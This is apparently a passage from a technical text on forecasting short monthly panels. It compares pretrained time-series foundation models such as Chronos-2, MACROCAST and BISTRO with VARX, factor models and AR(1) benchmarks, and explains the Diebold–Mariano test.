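### Pretraining and zero-shot forecasts

Developers train a pretrained forecaster on a large collection of other series. They hide the last part of each series, adjust the weights until the network predicts the hidden values well, and then fix the weights. A user gives the network the 60 months of sales and gets a forecast back without estimating anything. This is called zero-shot forecasting.

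*MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) reports that the 2024 version of Google's TimesFM has 200 million weights and was trained on about 100 billion observations. That is about 500 observations per weight, whereas the LSTM in the table above would have about 0.2.

Pretraining works like a prior. The Minnesota prior expresses a belief about how series usually behave, and a pretrained network's weights reflect how its training series behaved. For example, a network trained on many series that returned slowly to their averages can learn to forecast a slow return from a similar history. But the user cannot inspect or adjust the network's prior, and it may suit the panel poorly. Koyuncu and colleagues report that economic and financial data made up only about 0.1% of the training data for MOIRAI, a pretrained forecaster from Salesforce.

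The context window is the stretch of past data a network can use for one forecast. Sixty months fit easily in the context windows of current models. *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models* (Jing, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists the context limits of four models that accept external variables whose future values are known.

| Model | Longest context, in time steps | Longest horizon | Accepts drivers with only past values |
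|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 8,192 | 1,024 | Yes |
| TabPFN-TS | 4,096 | No limit | No |
| Moirai 1.0 | 1,120 | 128 | Yes |
| ApolloPFN | 1,095 | 128 | No |

TabPFN-TS and ApolloPFN require a separate forecast of any driver whose future values are unknown, such as the fuel price. Chronos-2 and Moirai can use the driver's past values alone. Many earlier pretrained forecasters, including the original Chronos and Lag-Llama, forecast one series at a time and can't use drivers. They would forecast each of the six regions separately, so they don't use earlier movements in one region to predict another.

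Chronos-2 can share information between series by alternating between attention across the months of a single series and attention across related series at the same point in time. Koyuncu and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because no single step can link last month's port sales to this month's inland sales. The link can still form in two steps, from the port's past to its present and then to the inland region. Either way, a pretrained network has to detect the port's lead from 60 months of data, just as a VARX does.

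### BISTRO

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) built a pretrained forecaster for economic data called BISTRO. Koyuncu and colleagues started from MOIRAI because it can handle several series at once, including series of different frequencies. But MOIRAI forecast economic series poorly and largely ignored outside drivers, so they fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on 4,925 series from 63 economies. Training a network of the same design on the BIS data alone gave worse results, which suggests that a panel of eight series is too small to train such a network from scratch.

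The model works in daily steps, so each monthly figure is repeated every day until the next release. It groups the days into patches of 32, about one month each. Sixty months make about 57 patches, just above the minimum of 48 required for each training series.

Koyuncu and colleagues tested BISTRO on 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023, which they had left out of the training data. The table gives RMSFEs relative to an AR(1), averaged across countries.

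| Target | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | BISTRO | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Inflation | MOIRAI | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| Unemployment | BISTRO | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Unemployment | MOIRAI | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.57 |

BISTRO was much better than the AR(1) for unemployment up to six months ahead, but not for inflation. It also did well on quarterly GDP growth at all but the longest horizon. For inflation in emerging economies, where short panels are common, MOIRAI was more accurate than BISTRO at every horizon, so fine-tuning on economic data did not help there.

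The AR(1) was a fairly weak benchmark. Koyuncu and colleagues estimated its coefficients once per test period and held them fixed. They also forecast inflation as a twelve-month change, which suits an AR(1) badly. If prices jumped last March, this measure will drop when that month leaves the twelve-month span, and an AR(1) cannot anticipate when. The histories were also long. According to a shorter account by the BIS (2026), each inflation forecast used 240 months of data, four times the length of the running example.

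BISTRO can also make conditional forecasts. Koyuncu and colleagues set the oil price 3% below its actual path, then 3% and 9% above it. The 3% rise had a larger medium-run effect on the inflation forecast than the 3% fall, and the 9% rise had more than three times the effect of the 3% rise. A linear VARX can't produce either pattern. But Koyuncu and colleagues did not test whether such forecasts are accurate, and caution that the differences reflect past co-movements rather than causal effects.

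### When simple methods catch up

Pretrained forecasters should help most when there is little data for estimating a model. Jerome and Simon (2026) tested this on 30 datasets in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* They fitted seasonal last-value, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost (decision-tree ensemble) models to between 2% and 100% of the training data, then compared the most accurate of these with the most accurate of six zero-shot pretrained forecasters from the Chronos, Moirai and Lag-Llama families.

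On 16 datasets, the pretrained forecasters did better than the simple methods at every training size. On six others, a simple method caught up with 5% of the data or less, and on the remaining eight it needed at least 20%. Jerome and Simon recommend a zero-shot forecast when a series is seasonal and has fewer than 700 training observations. They advise checking simple methods again as data accumulate.

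The running example seems to fit this rule, but results on the study's monthly datasets suggest otherwise. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error when the simple methods used all the training data.

| Dataset | Training months | Best pretrained forecaster | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 competition | 46 | 0.357 | 0.351 (ARIMA) |
| M3 competition | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |
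| Hospital | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (exponential smoothing) |
| Tourism | 145 | 1.364 | 1.108 (seasonal last value) |
| FRED-MD | 436 | 0.638 | 0.594 (exponential smoothing) |

A simple method did best on all five datasets, including the three with about 50 months of training data. On the M3, hospital and tourism data, it was already ahead with 24 to 29 months, the smallest training sets on which Jerome and Simon could fit the simple methods. The rule is based partly on cases with too little data to fit a simple method.

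The design also favoured the pretrained forecasters. They received the full history before each forecast at every training size, while the simple methods estimated their parameters from only part of it.

However, each of these datasets is a single series made by averaging up to 50 or 100 standardised ones. The three shortest have only enough data for one test period each, so one unusual year could decide the result. The comparison in which TimesFM-3 tied with simple methods at 48 months is stronger evidence because it covered 1,000 series.

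Jerome and Simon also found that fine-tuning on a short series is risky. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. At full training size, it increased the error by 51% on the M4 monthly series and by 23% on the tourism series. Updating all the weights could be far worse. On small fractions of the hospital data, the largest Moirai model had scaled errors of 20 to 26, compared with 1.2 for the best zero-shot forecast. Similarly, Carriero and colleagues cite a finding that Chronos-2's forecasts mostly got worse after fine-tuning on a short macroeconomic sample.

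A pretrained forecaster avoids overfitting to the short panel only if it is not retrained on that panel. With 60 months of data, using it zero-shot is safer.

### MACROCAST

MACROCAST is an attempt to fine-tune a small network without this problem. It has about one million weights, compared with about 120 million for Chronos-2, and Carriero and colleagues trained it almost entirely on simulated data. Using simulated data also avoids leakage, where a network's training data include the values it later forecasts.

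The network is a recurrent one whose hidden state follows

Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)xₜ

where A and B depend on the current month's data, so the coefficients change from month to month. For later months, the network uses its own forecasts as inputs, much as a forecaster iterates a VAR.

In the first stage, pretraining, Carriero and colleagues generated about ten million artificial series. These included trends with seasonal patterns, smooth random curves, sudden steps and spikes, and series that return to an average that can shift. The network learned to predict the next 1 to 60 values of each series from its earlier values. Training took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

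The network produces nine quantiles for each month, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The training penalty for the 90th percentile is 0.9 per unit when the forecast is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high, which pushes the forecast up to a level that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. The 50th percentile is the point forecast.

The second stage adapts the network to economic data. For each data vintage (the data as published at one date), Carriero and colleagues did the following:

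1. They estimated several standard models on the FRED-MD file of that date. These were a dynamic factor model with up to three factors, Bayesian VARs with two lags and a Minnesota-type prior, and a separate autoregression for each series.
2. They simulated 300 panels from the factor model, 500 from the Bayesian VARs and 400 from the autoregressions. They added 900 panels made by joining random blocks of the actual data. Each panel covers 400 months.
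3. They continued the network's training on random pieces of these panels. Each piece covered 240 months and between 32 and 126 series. They shuffled the order of the series and added a little noise, so that the network could not simply memorise the panels.

The training in step 3 takes nine minutes, and the whole procedure takes less than 45. The simulated panels act as a prior. A network trained on them learns to make forecasts suited to a mixture of factor models, VARs and autoregressions. In this respect, it is closer to averaging several linear models than to finding new patterns in the data.

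Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST on 123 FRED-MD series from August 1999 to December 2024, using only the data available at each forecast origin. They excluded forecasts for the first half of 2020. MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for about 80% of series-horizon pairs, and for 86% of series one month ahead. The table gives the median RMSFE relative to the AR(1).

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
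|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST's gains over the AR(1) are widespread but small, with a median of 2.9% at one month and 0.5% at twelve. At one month, its median error relative to the AR(1) is about 2% lower than the Bayesian VAR's, less than 1% lower than the factor model's, and almost the same as that of Chronos-2, which had no economic fine-tuning.

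More importantly, MACROCAST rarely fails badly. At twelve months, the factor model and the Bayesian VAR had errors more than 10% above the AR(1)'s for about a quarter of the series. For the federal funds rate one month ahead, the Bayesian VAR's relative RMSFE was 1.56, against 0.86 for MACROCAST. This Bayesian VAR, like the one in the VARX-L tests, could not shrink cross lags more than own lags, which may have hurt its accuracy.

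The best model also depends on the series. For US employment one month ahead, MACROCAST scored 0.75, the Bayesian VAR 0.86 and the factor model 0.87. For the unemployment rate, the Bayesian VAR scored 0.81, much better than MACROCAST's 0.96. For housing series twelve months ahead, the median was 0.76 for Chronos-2 and 0.92 for MACROCAST. MACROCAST gained most around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. The AR(1) was hard to beat in calm expansions, and it forecast the federal funds rate better than MACROCAST when the rate rose steadily in 2022 and 2023.

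The results are weaker evidence about short panels than they seem, because the models that produced the network's fine-tuning panels had at least 200 months of data. The network itself uses at most about ten years of data at forecast time, which is within the range of a short panel. A company could simulate panels from a Bayesian VAR fitted to its own 60 months of data, but those panels would reflect the VAR's estimation error.

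A forecaster can instead download a pretrained version from Hugging Face's *MacroCast* page, which lists one for each data cutoff. Each version accepts any panel of stationary monthly series, so it can be tried on the six regions without further training. But its economic fine-tuning used US national data, which may not resemble regional sales of a young product.

### Feeding factors to a pretrained forecaster

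A forecaster can also combine a factor model with a pretrained network. Jing and colleagues at Amazon first estimate a dynamic factor model and forecast its factors. They then give the network each target's history, with the past and forecast values of the factors as covariates. In a second version, the network forecasts the factor model's errors, and they add the predicted errors to the factor model's own forecast.

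The test used 155 daily supply-chain series covering 3,006 days. Four were broad totals and the rest were more detailed. The factors described trends, annual and weekly patterns, and the effects of special events. The table gives RMSFEs for Chronos-2 forecasts up to 128 days ahead.

| Method | Broad totals | Detailed series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with the target's history only | 0.127 | 0.269 |
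| Chronos-2 with event dates | 0.088 | 0.257 |
| Chronos-2 with factors | 0.070 | 0.251 |
| Chronos-2 with factors, forecasting the factor model's errors | 0.070 | 0.308 |
| Factor model alone | 0.072 | 0.474 |

Jing and colleagues tuned the factor model carefully for the broad totals, and the combination was only about 2% to 3% better than the factor model alone. They tuned it less well for the detailed series. The network then did much better than the factor model, but the factors improved on simple event dates by only about 2%. Forecasting the factor model's errors also did worse on the detailed series, because that model's mistakes carried into the final forecast.

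Factors from a few well-measured series may be enough to forecast more detailed ones. For the 139 most detailed series, Chronos-2 was about as accurate with factors from the top-level total alone as with factors from every level. A company could therefore estimate a factor on its national data and use it to forecast a new region.

Adding factors cut TabPFN-TS's error on the broad totals from 0.283 to 0.075 but raised Moirai 1.0's error from 0.168 to 0.181.

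Jing and colleagues also tested how forecasts respond when a planner changes a factor by hand, for example to raise the expected trend. The final forecast followed the change closely when the network forecast the factor model's errors, but dampened it when the network forecast the target directly. A company that uses forecasts for scenario planning may therefore prefer to have the network forecast the errors, if its factor model is good.

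Gains this large are unlikely in the running example. The most useful factor in Amazon's data described the effects of events, whose dates are often known in advance. The forecaster would have to predict the common factor in six regions' sales, and about 20% of the estimated factor's variance would be noise. The version built on errors also needs care in a short sample, because the network would learn from the model's errors on the fitted months, which are smaller than its errors on new months. A sensible first trial is to give Chronos-2 each region's sales, the announced tax changes and one factor, then compare its forecasts with an average of simple single-series forecasts.

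## What comparisons on monthly data show

Forecasters who favour VARXs, factor models or pretrained networks disagree about whether adding other series improves on forecasts from a series' own past, whether outside drivers still help when they must be forecast too, and whether pretraining can make up for a short history. Head-to-head tests offer evidence on each question, but the large tests use records at least five times as long as the 60 months in the running example.

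### A test on 120 US series

The broadest comparison is by Carriero and colleagues, who forecast 120 FRED-MD series up to twelve months ahead. They first estimated the econometric models on the 300 months from January 1960 to December 1984, then added one month at a time and repeated the forecasts. The main results cover 1985 to 2019, and the benchmark is an AR(1) for each series.

The Bayesian VAR has a Minnesota-type prior. The factor model regresses each series on its own lags and lags of the panel's first principal component. Carriero and colleagues also tested two nonlinear models and six pretrained forecasters, used zero-shot. Of the six, only Moirai, TimesFM and Chronos were competitive with the AR(1). The table gives the median and the worst relative RMSFE across the 120 series, and includes later versions of Moirai and Chronos.

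| Model | 1 month, median | 1 month, worst | 12 months, median | 12 months, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 1.158 | 0.999 | 1.162 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 1.103 | 0.999 | 1.125 |
| Moirai-large | 0.999 | 1.436 | 1.001 | 1.324 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.968 | 1.068 | 0.995 | 1.189 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 1.086 | 0.993 | 1.083 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 1.101 | 0.979 | 1.102 |

TimesFM's median error relative to the AR(1) was 1.014 at one month, and its worst result was 1.48, for manufacturing capacity utilisation. The typical gain over an AR(1) was at most about 5% one month ahead and 2% or less a year ahead. The Bayesian VAR and the factor model were rarely much worse than the AR(1), while the early pretrained models sometimes were.

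### Gains from the other series

The Bayesian VAR and the factor model did well on the 31 labour-market series, with median relative RMSFEs of 0.954 and 0.930 one month ahead. They cut errors by about 5% for output and income but hardly changed them for prices (0.998 and 1.002). By twelve months, the labour-market gains had almost disappeared, but for housing the Bayesian VAR's median improved from 1.007 at one month to 0.862 at twelve.

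However, beating an AR(1) does not prove that the other series helped, because the AR(1) uses only last month's value of the target, whereas the Bayesian VAR and the factor model can also use older values. The original Chronos and TimesFM both forecast each series from its own past alone. One month ahead, Chronos's median was slightly better than the factor model's, and the table compares TimesFM with the two multivariate models.

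| Target | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Employment | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Industrial production | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| Capacity utilisation | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.48 |

For the first three targets, TimesFM's forecasts from each target's own past were about as good as the multivariate forecasts, or better. Hourly earnings are a clear example, because Carriero and colleagues difference their logarithm twice. Suppose earnings growth is noise around a constant average, with variance 1. Its monthly change then has variance 2, and an unusually high change tends to reverse the next month. The best AR(1) for this change has a coefficient of −0.5 and an error variance of 1.5. A model that uses many past months of the same series can bring the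 error variance close to 1, for an RMSFE relative to the AR(1) of √(1/1.5) = 0.82. This is roughly the gain in the table, and it requires no other series.

For the last three targets, the multivariate models beat the AR(1) and TimesFM did not. These targets entered the models in levels, so they are very persistent, and Carriero and colleagues found that TimesFM does badly on persistent series in general. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the multivariate models' advantage over TimesFM comes from this weakness and how much from using the other series.

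A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only which series it receives. *Chronos-2* (2026), a paper on Amazon's forecaster, reports such a test on the components of Germany's consumer price index from 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each component alone, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and the theta method. Forecasting the components together made it clearly more accurate. These data favour joint forecasting because energy costs and tax changes move many prices in the same few months.

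*Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar result for US shares and Treasury rates. Joint forecasts beat separate ones for both, and the gains were larger for Treasury rates. Rates on bonds of different maturities are closely tied, so they probably contain more shared information than six regions' sales do. The study covers only one model and one set of assets.

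Chronos-2's training may help explain these gains. In the slides *Chronos-2*, Guerron (2026) describes how the model's developers built artificial panels from single series. They mixed some series within the same time step and others across time steps, so the model trained on many examples of one series leading another. In the VARX-L tests, which also kept the model fixed, adding US series cut the squared error of one-quarter-ahead Canadian forecasts by about 3%.

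Gains also shrink when forecasters have only the data published at the time. The table compares median relative RMSFEs from the 1985–2019 test, which used revised data, with those from MACROCAST's real-time test, which covered August 1999 to December 2024.

| Model | 1 month, revised data | 1 month, real time | 12 months, revised data | 12 months, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.029 |
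| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 0.996 |

Every model lost between 40% and 60% of its one-month gain in the real-time test. Data revisions are one possible reason, but the test also covered different years, allowed up to eight factors instead of one, and differenced interest rates. Carriero and colleagues found that the Bayesian VAR beat the AR(1) for 53% of series at one month and 17% at twelve. On 18 headline series, such as employment and industrial production, the Bayesian VAR and the factor model both had a median relative error of 1.000 at one month, no better than the AR(1).

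In the running example, the case for including other regions is therefore strongest for forecasts one to three months ahead and for regions with a known reason to lead the rest.

### Drivers that someone has to forecast

These comparisons provide less evidence about outside drivers, because none of them includes a VARX scored both with the drivers' actual future values and with forecasts of those values. The Bayesian VAR forecasts every variable itself, and the factor model uses only values known at the forecast origin. The comparisons do show how hard it is to forecast the kinds of series that companies use as drivers.

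Carriero and colleagues report separate results for the dollar–pound exchange rate, metals prices and the S&P 500. Across four horizons from one to twelve months, none of the six models in those results beat the AR(1) by more than 1% on any of these series. The series enter the models as monthly growth rates, which are close to unpredictable, so the best forecast of next month's growth is usually near its average.

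A driver that nobody can forecast is useful only through its lagged effects. In the earlier fuel price example, fuel price growth has a standard deviation of 3, its effect on South's sales is −0.2, and the remaining error variance is 1. If the effect is immediate and the best fuel forecast is the average, the RMSFE is 1.17, the same as omitting fuel. If the effect takes a month, the relevant fuel figure is already known, and the one-month RMSFE falls to 1.00. Two months ahead, it is back to 1.17. Such a driver helps only as far ahead as its lag, so it can improve forecasts six months ahead only if its effects take at least six months.

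Interest rates are easier to forecast because they move slowly. Chen and Wang forecast the federal funds rate for 2020 to 2024 with a lasso regression, and its errors show how quickly this advantage fades. Suppose each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers monthly sales growth by 0.8 points, the rate varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the remaining error variance is again 1. The table gives the RMSFE of the sales forecast, calculated from the lasso's errors.

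| Months ahead | RMSFE of the interest rate forecast | RMSFE of sales, with the forecast rate | RMSFE of sales, without the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.89 |
| 12 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.89 |

Having to forecast the rate adds almost no error to sales forecasts one month ahead, but including the rate barely improves forecasts a year ahead. The gains at short horizons would be smaller in practice, because recent sales already reflect much of the effect of a slow-moving rate. The errors at longer horizons would be smaller in calmer years, since the Federal Reserve raised rates unusually fast in 2022 and 2023.

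The forecast of a driver can also depend more on how the forecaster treats its trend than on the choice of model. For the federal funds rate one month ahead, the Bayesian VAR had a relative RMSFE of 0.85 when the rate entered in levels and 1.56 in the real-time test, where it entered as monthly changes. Carriero and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier results to the transformation.

The evidence is stronger for adding drivers whose future values are known. Event dates, for example, clearly improved Chronos-2's forecasts in the Amazon supply-chain test. In the running example, an already announced tax change is therefore a safer addition than the fuel price.

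### Networks trained only on the target data

The two nonlinear models in the 120-series comparison were not pretrained. One is a small neural network that forecasts each series from its own last twelve monthly values. The other, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), sums the predictions of 250 small decision trees and can also use the other series.

For labour-market series one month ahead, the neural network had the best median relative RMSFE of seven models, at 0.905. But for interest and exchange rates its median was 1.166, and BART's was 1.176. Carriero and colleagues found that both models get worse as a series becomes more persistent. For several series close to a random walk, the network's relative RMSFE was above 1.5. These failures occurred even with 300 months of data, so a network trained on 60 months of trending sales would be riskier still.

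Chen and Wang compared two small transformers with a lasso regression on three monthly US series starting in 1960: consumer price inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate. They fitted the first models on data up to December 2014, chose settings using forecasts made from then to December 2018, and tested forecasts for 2020 to 2024.

The lasso and the first transformer forecast the change from the latest value, then add that value back. The lasso uses the past 24 months of data. The first transformer treats each of those months as a separate input and has 2,908 parameters. The second transformer groups the 24 months into two 12-month patches and processes each series separately, using the same weights for every series. It has 2,628 parameters and forecasts the level of each series directly.

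The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points, with inflation and production growth at annual rates. The last two rows give each model's RMSFE relative to a last-value forecast, averaged over the three series and four horizons.

| Target | Months ahead | Lasso | Unpatched transformer | Patched transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1 | 3.37 | 3.68 | 3.33 |
| Inflation | 12 | 4.15 | 5.22 | 4.20 |
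| Production growth | 1 | 27.99 | 33.54 | 27.08 |
| Production growth | 12 | 11.17 | 29.28 | 11.06 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Interest rate | 12 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.23 |
| Average relative RMSFE, 2020–2024 | 1 to 12 | 0.795 | 0.926 | 0.987 |
| Average relative RMSFE, 2021–2024 | 1 to 12 | 0.821 | 0.896 | 1.052 |

The lasso had the lowest average error of the three, whether or not the test included 2020. Errors for production growth were very large, partly because Chen and Wang kept the pandemic months. The patched transformer beat the lasso in seven of the eight comparisons for inflation and production growth, but its error for the interest rate one month ahead was 2.5 times the lasso's. One likely reason is that the transformer doesn't start from the latest value, which is an excellent forecast of next month's interest rate.

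The patched transformer was also the best of 192 configurations in validation, with a loss of 0.255 against 0.303 for the unpatched one, but its average test score was worse than the unpatched one's. For validation, Chen and Wang divided each squared error by the variance of the series in the first training sample, whereas for the test average they compared each error with the last-value forecast's error.

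Suppose the interest rate had a standard deviation of 4 points in the training sample. The patched model's one-month error of 0.63 points then adds only 0.63²/4² = 0.02 to the validation measure. That error is small compared with the rate's historical swings but large compared with the last-value forecast's error. A forecaster should therefore choose settings using the same score that will be used to evaluate the final forecasts.

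The lasso's 0.795 overstates its advantage because the benchmark is a last-value forecast. If monthly growth were pure noise, forecasting its average would have half the squared error of forecasting its last value, and would score √(1/2) = 0.71 on this measure. Two of the three targets are growth rates, so much of the lasso's gain may come from the weak benchmark. An AR(1) would have been a more informative one. Chen and Wang had also already seen the 2020 to 2024 results when they added the patched design, and they call the comparison exploratory.

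### Pretraining and the missing months

Pretrained forecasters have improved quickly. In the 120-series comparison, Chronos-2 had the lowest median at every horizon among the six models in the table above. The second generation of Moirai was a tenth the size of the best first-generation model, and its worst result at one month improved from 1.436 to 1.068.

Part of the measured accuracy may come from leakage. Lag-Llama, Moirai and IBM's small model TTM were trained on a public collection that contains much of FRED-MD. For US housing starts twelve months ahead, TimesFM had a relative RMSFE of 0.48 and forecast the slump that began in 2007 almost perfectly, but Carriero and colleagues note that its training data include that recession.

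The pretrained models could not be retrained on older data, so the linear models were given the same kind of advantage. The Bayesian VAR and the factor model were estimated on all data up to December 2022, then scored again on 1985 to 2019. Both then beat the AR(1) for most series and horizons and were much more accurate than Moirai and TimesFM.

This experiment probably exaggerates the effect of leakage, because the linear models were fitted to the same months they forecast, while FRED-MD is a tiny part of a pretrained model's data. But it also shows how much accuracy the linear models lose when their coefficients are estimated from past data alone. They lose accuracy even with 300 months or more, and the loss would be larger with 60.

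Carriero and colleagues tested 2020 to 2022 separately, leaving out forecasts made from March to June 2020. All the models were less accurate than before 2020 and had difficulty beating the AR(1). Moirai-large and Chronos were the best pretrained models, and were about as accurate as the Bayesian VAR and the factor model. The linear models made some very large errors in the second half of 2020, and those of the factor model were mostly in forecasts of interest rates and spreads. Carriero and colleagues see a possible advantage for pretrained models after structural breaks, but these models' training data included the pandemic, so a forecaster in 2020 might not have had the same results.

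The BIS reports that BISTRO correctly forecast that the 2021 rise in inflation would last, while standard benchmarks forecast a return to the average. An autoregression fitted to years of low inflation mechanically forecasts such a return, and the small-sample bias in its coefficients makes the forecast return faster. A pretrained model may have learned from other countries' histories that inflation can stay high. This is only one episode, though, and in wider tests BISTRO was less accurate than an AR(1) for inflation one and twelve months ahead.

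*Macroeconomics with foundation models* (Guerrón-Quintana, Kumar and Liang, 2026) also compares Chronos-2 directly with Bayesian VARs. According to Carriero and colleagues, the comparison used small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was widest during crises, when structural breaks make linear models unreliable. Guerrón-Quintana is an Amazon Scholar, so he has a tie to the model's developer. In the MACROCAST test, run by researchers without that tie, Chronos-2 was also more accurate than the Bayesian VAR at the median.

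Outside economics, *Chronos-2* reports a test on weekly rates of respiratory illness in 31 European countries. When the model forecast each series alone, its one-week-ahead forecasts were competitive with those of RespiCast, which combines forecasts from many epidemiological and statistical models. This suggests that a zero-shot forecast is a reasonable starting point where no one has built a specialised model.

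Carriero and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layers of TimesFM and Moirai-large on FRED-MD, at most about 10 million weights, and the forecasts were similar to the zero-shot ones or slightly better. When they updated all of Moirai's weights, it overfitted severely.

Carriero and colleagues fitted a Bayesian VAR, used a pretrained model to forecast its errors, and added the two forecasts. The combination was consistently more accurate than either model alone, mainly because it avoided the pretrained models' occasional extreme errors.

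Combining the Bayesian VAR with a pretrained model helped largely because the two did badly on different series. One month ahead, the Bayesian VAR's errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of TimesFM, 0.33 with those of Moirai-large and 0.52 with those of Chronos. The errors of Moirai-large and Chronos had a correlation of 0.80, so combining those two would help less. Six months ahead, the correlation between the Bayesian VAR's errors and those of Chronos had risen to 0.84, and the combination helped less. In a 60-month panel, averaging the two forecasts is safer than having a network forecast the VAR's errors, because a VAR's errors are misleadingly small on the months it was fitted to.

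### How short the records were

Most of the best-known evidence comes from samples of 200 months or more. For each comparison, the table gives the length of the shortest history used to make any forecast. Where a test used a single short record, it gives the length of the whole record.

| Comparison | Shortest history | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Wang, three US series | 660 months | Lasso regression, transformers |
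| Carriero and colleagues, 120 US series | 300 months | Bayesian VAR, factor model, neural and pretrained models |
| Nicholson and colleagues, 40 US series | About 130 quarters | Shrunken VARXs, Bayesian VAR, factor model |
| Poghosyan and Poghosyan, Armenia | 96 quarters in all | Factor models |
| Lin and colleagues, Japan | 87 quarters in all | VARs, with and without data from other countries |
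| Ebrahim and colleagues, M4 series | 24 months | Single-series methods, TimesFM-3 |
| Jerome and Simon, monthly datasets | About 24 months | Single-series methods, pretrained models |

The tests on fewer than 60 months of data forecast each series alone, and the tests that use several series together have much longer records. None of them compares a VARX, a factor model, a state-space model and a neural model on the same short monthly panel. Older factor-model studies by Stock and Watson and by McCracken and Ng come closer in length, because their first forecasts used only about ten years of data, but their later forecasts used far more.

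The factor model's result is the easiest to translate to 60 months. Its median relative RMSFE of 0.965 one month ahead means about 7% less squared error than the AR(1). A factor estimated from six regions is less precise than one estimated from 120 series, which would lose about a fifth of that gain in the running example. The factor model also estimates one more coefficient than the AR(1), which would add nearly 2% to the squared error. Together, these two losses would bring the relative RMSFE to about 0.98.

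An unrestricted VARX(2, 1) would probably forecast worse than the AR(1). To break even with 60 months of data, it must explain 27% of the variance that the AR(1) leaves unexplained, which corresponds to a relative RMSFE of about 0.85 in a very long sample. In the 120-series comparison, the Bayesian VAR reached that level one month ahead only for series in the labour-market and interest-rate groups. The comparison is rough because the Bayesian VAR used shrinkage and many more series, but both differences are also reasons to expect less from a plain VARX on six regions.

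Shorter histories do not clearly widen a pretrained model's lead over an AR(1). In the test by Ebrahim and colleagues, cutting the histories to 48 months raised TimesFM-3's error by about 3%, while Sawyer's formula implies a rise of about 2% for an AR(1). The same cut raised the error of automatic ARIMA by about 8%. The advantage of pretraining therefore seems largest over models that have a lot to estimate or select, and an unrestricted VARX has far more to estimate than any single-series model.

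## Whether a short record can show which model is best

Sixty months of data rarely provide enough forecasts to rank the candidate models, though it is natural to test them on the forecaster's own panel because none of the published comparisons used it. Even if the first forecast is made at month 36, there are only 24 one-month-ahead forecasts per region and 13 twelve-month-ahead ones. Consecutive twelve-month-ahead forecasts overlap by 11 months, so one bad winter affects most of the 13.

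The test also puts large models at a greater disadvantage than the final forecast will. The first VARX(2, 1) has 34 rows of data for its 17 coefficients, which gives an error multiplier of 2.06 by Sawyer's formula. By month 59 the multiplier has fallen to 1.43, while the AR(1)'s has fallen only from 1.06 to 1.04.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the usual test of whether a gap in accuracy could be luck in 1995. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, describe it together with later refinements. For P forecasts made h months ahead, the steps are:

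1. For each test month, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's. The result is the loss difference, dₜ, which is positive when the model did better.
2. Average the loss differences to get d̄.
3. Estimate their long-run variance, ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁), where γ̂₀ is the variance of the loss differences and γ̂ⱼ is their covariance with the values j months earlier. The covariances allow for the overlap between forecasts. With h = 1, only γ̂₀ remains.
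4. Calculate DM = √P × d̄ / ω̂.

In a long sample, a DM value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In a short one, this rule finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

and comparing the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold.

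Suppose that over 24 months the AR(1) has an RMSFE of 1.00 for one region and a factor model has 0.90. The mean squared errors are 1.00 and 0.81, so d̄ = 0.19. Suppose also that the loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.83, which is typical when the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Then DM = 4.90 × 0.19/0.83 = 1.12, and multiplying by the correction factor √(23/24) = 0.98 gives 1.10. The threshold is 2.07, so this 10% gain is far from significant. If the models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 28% of samples.

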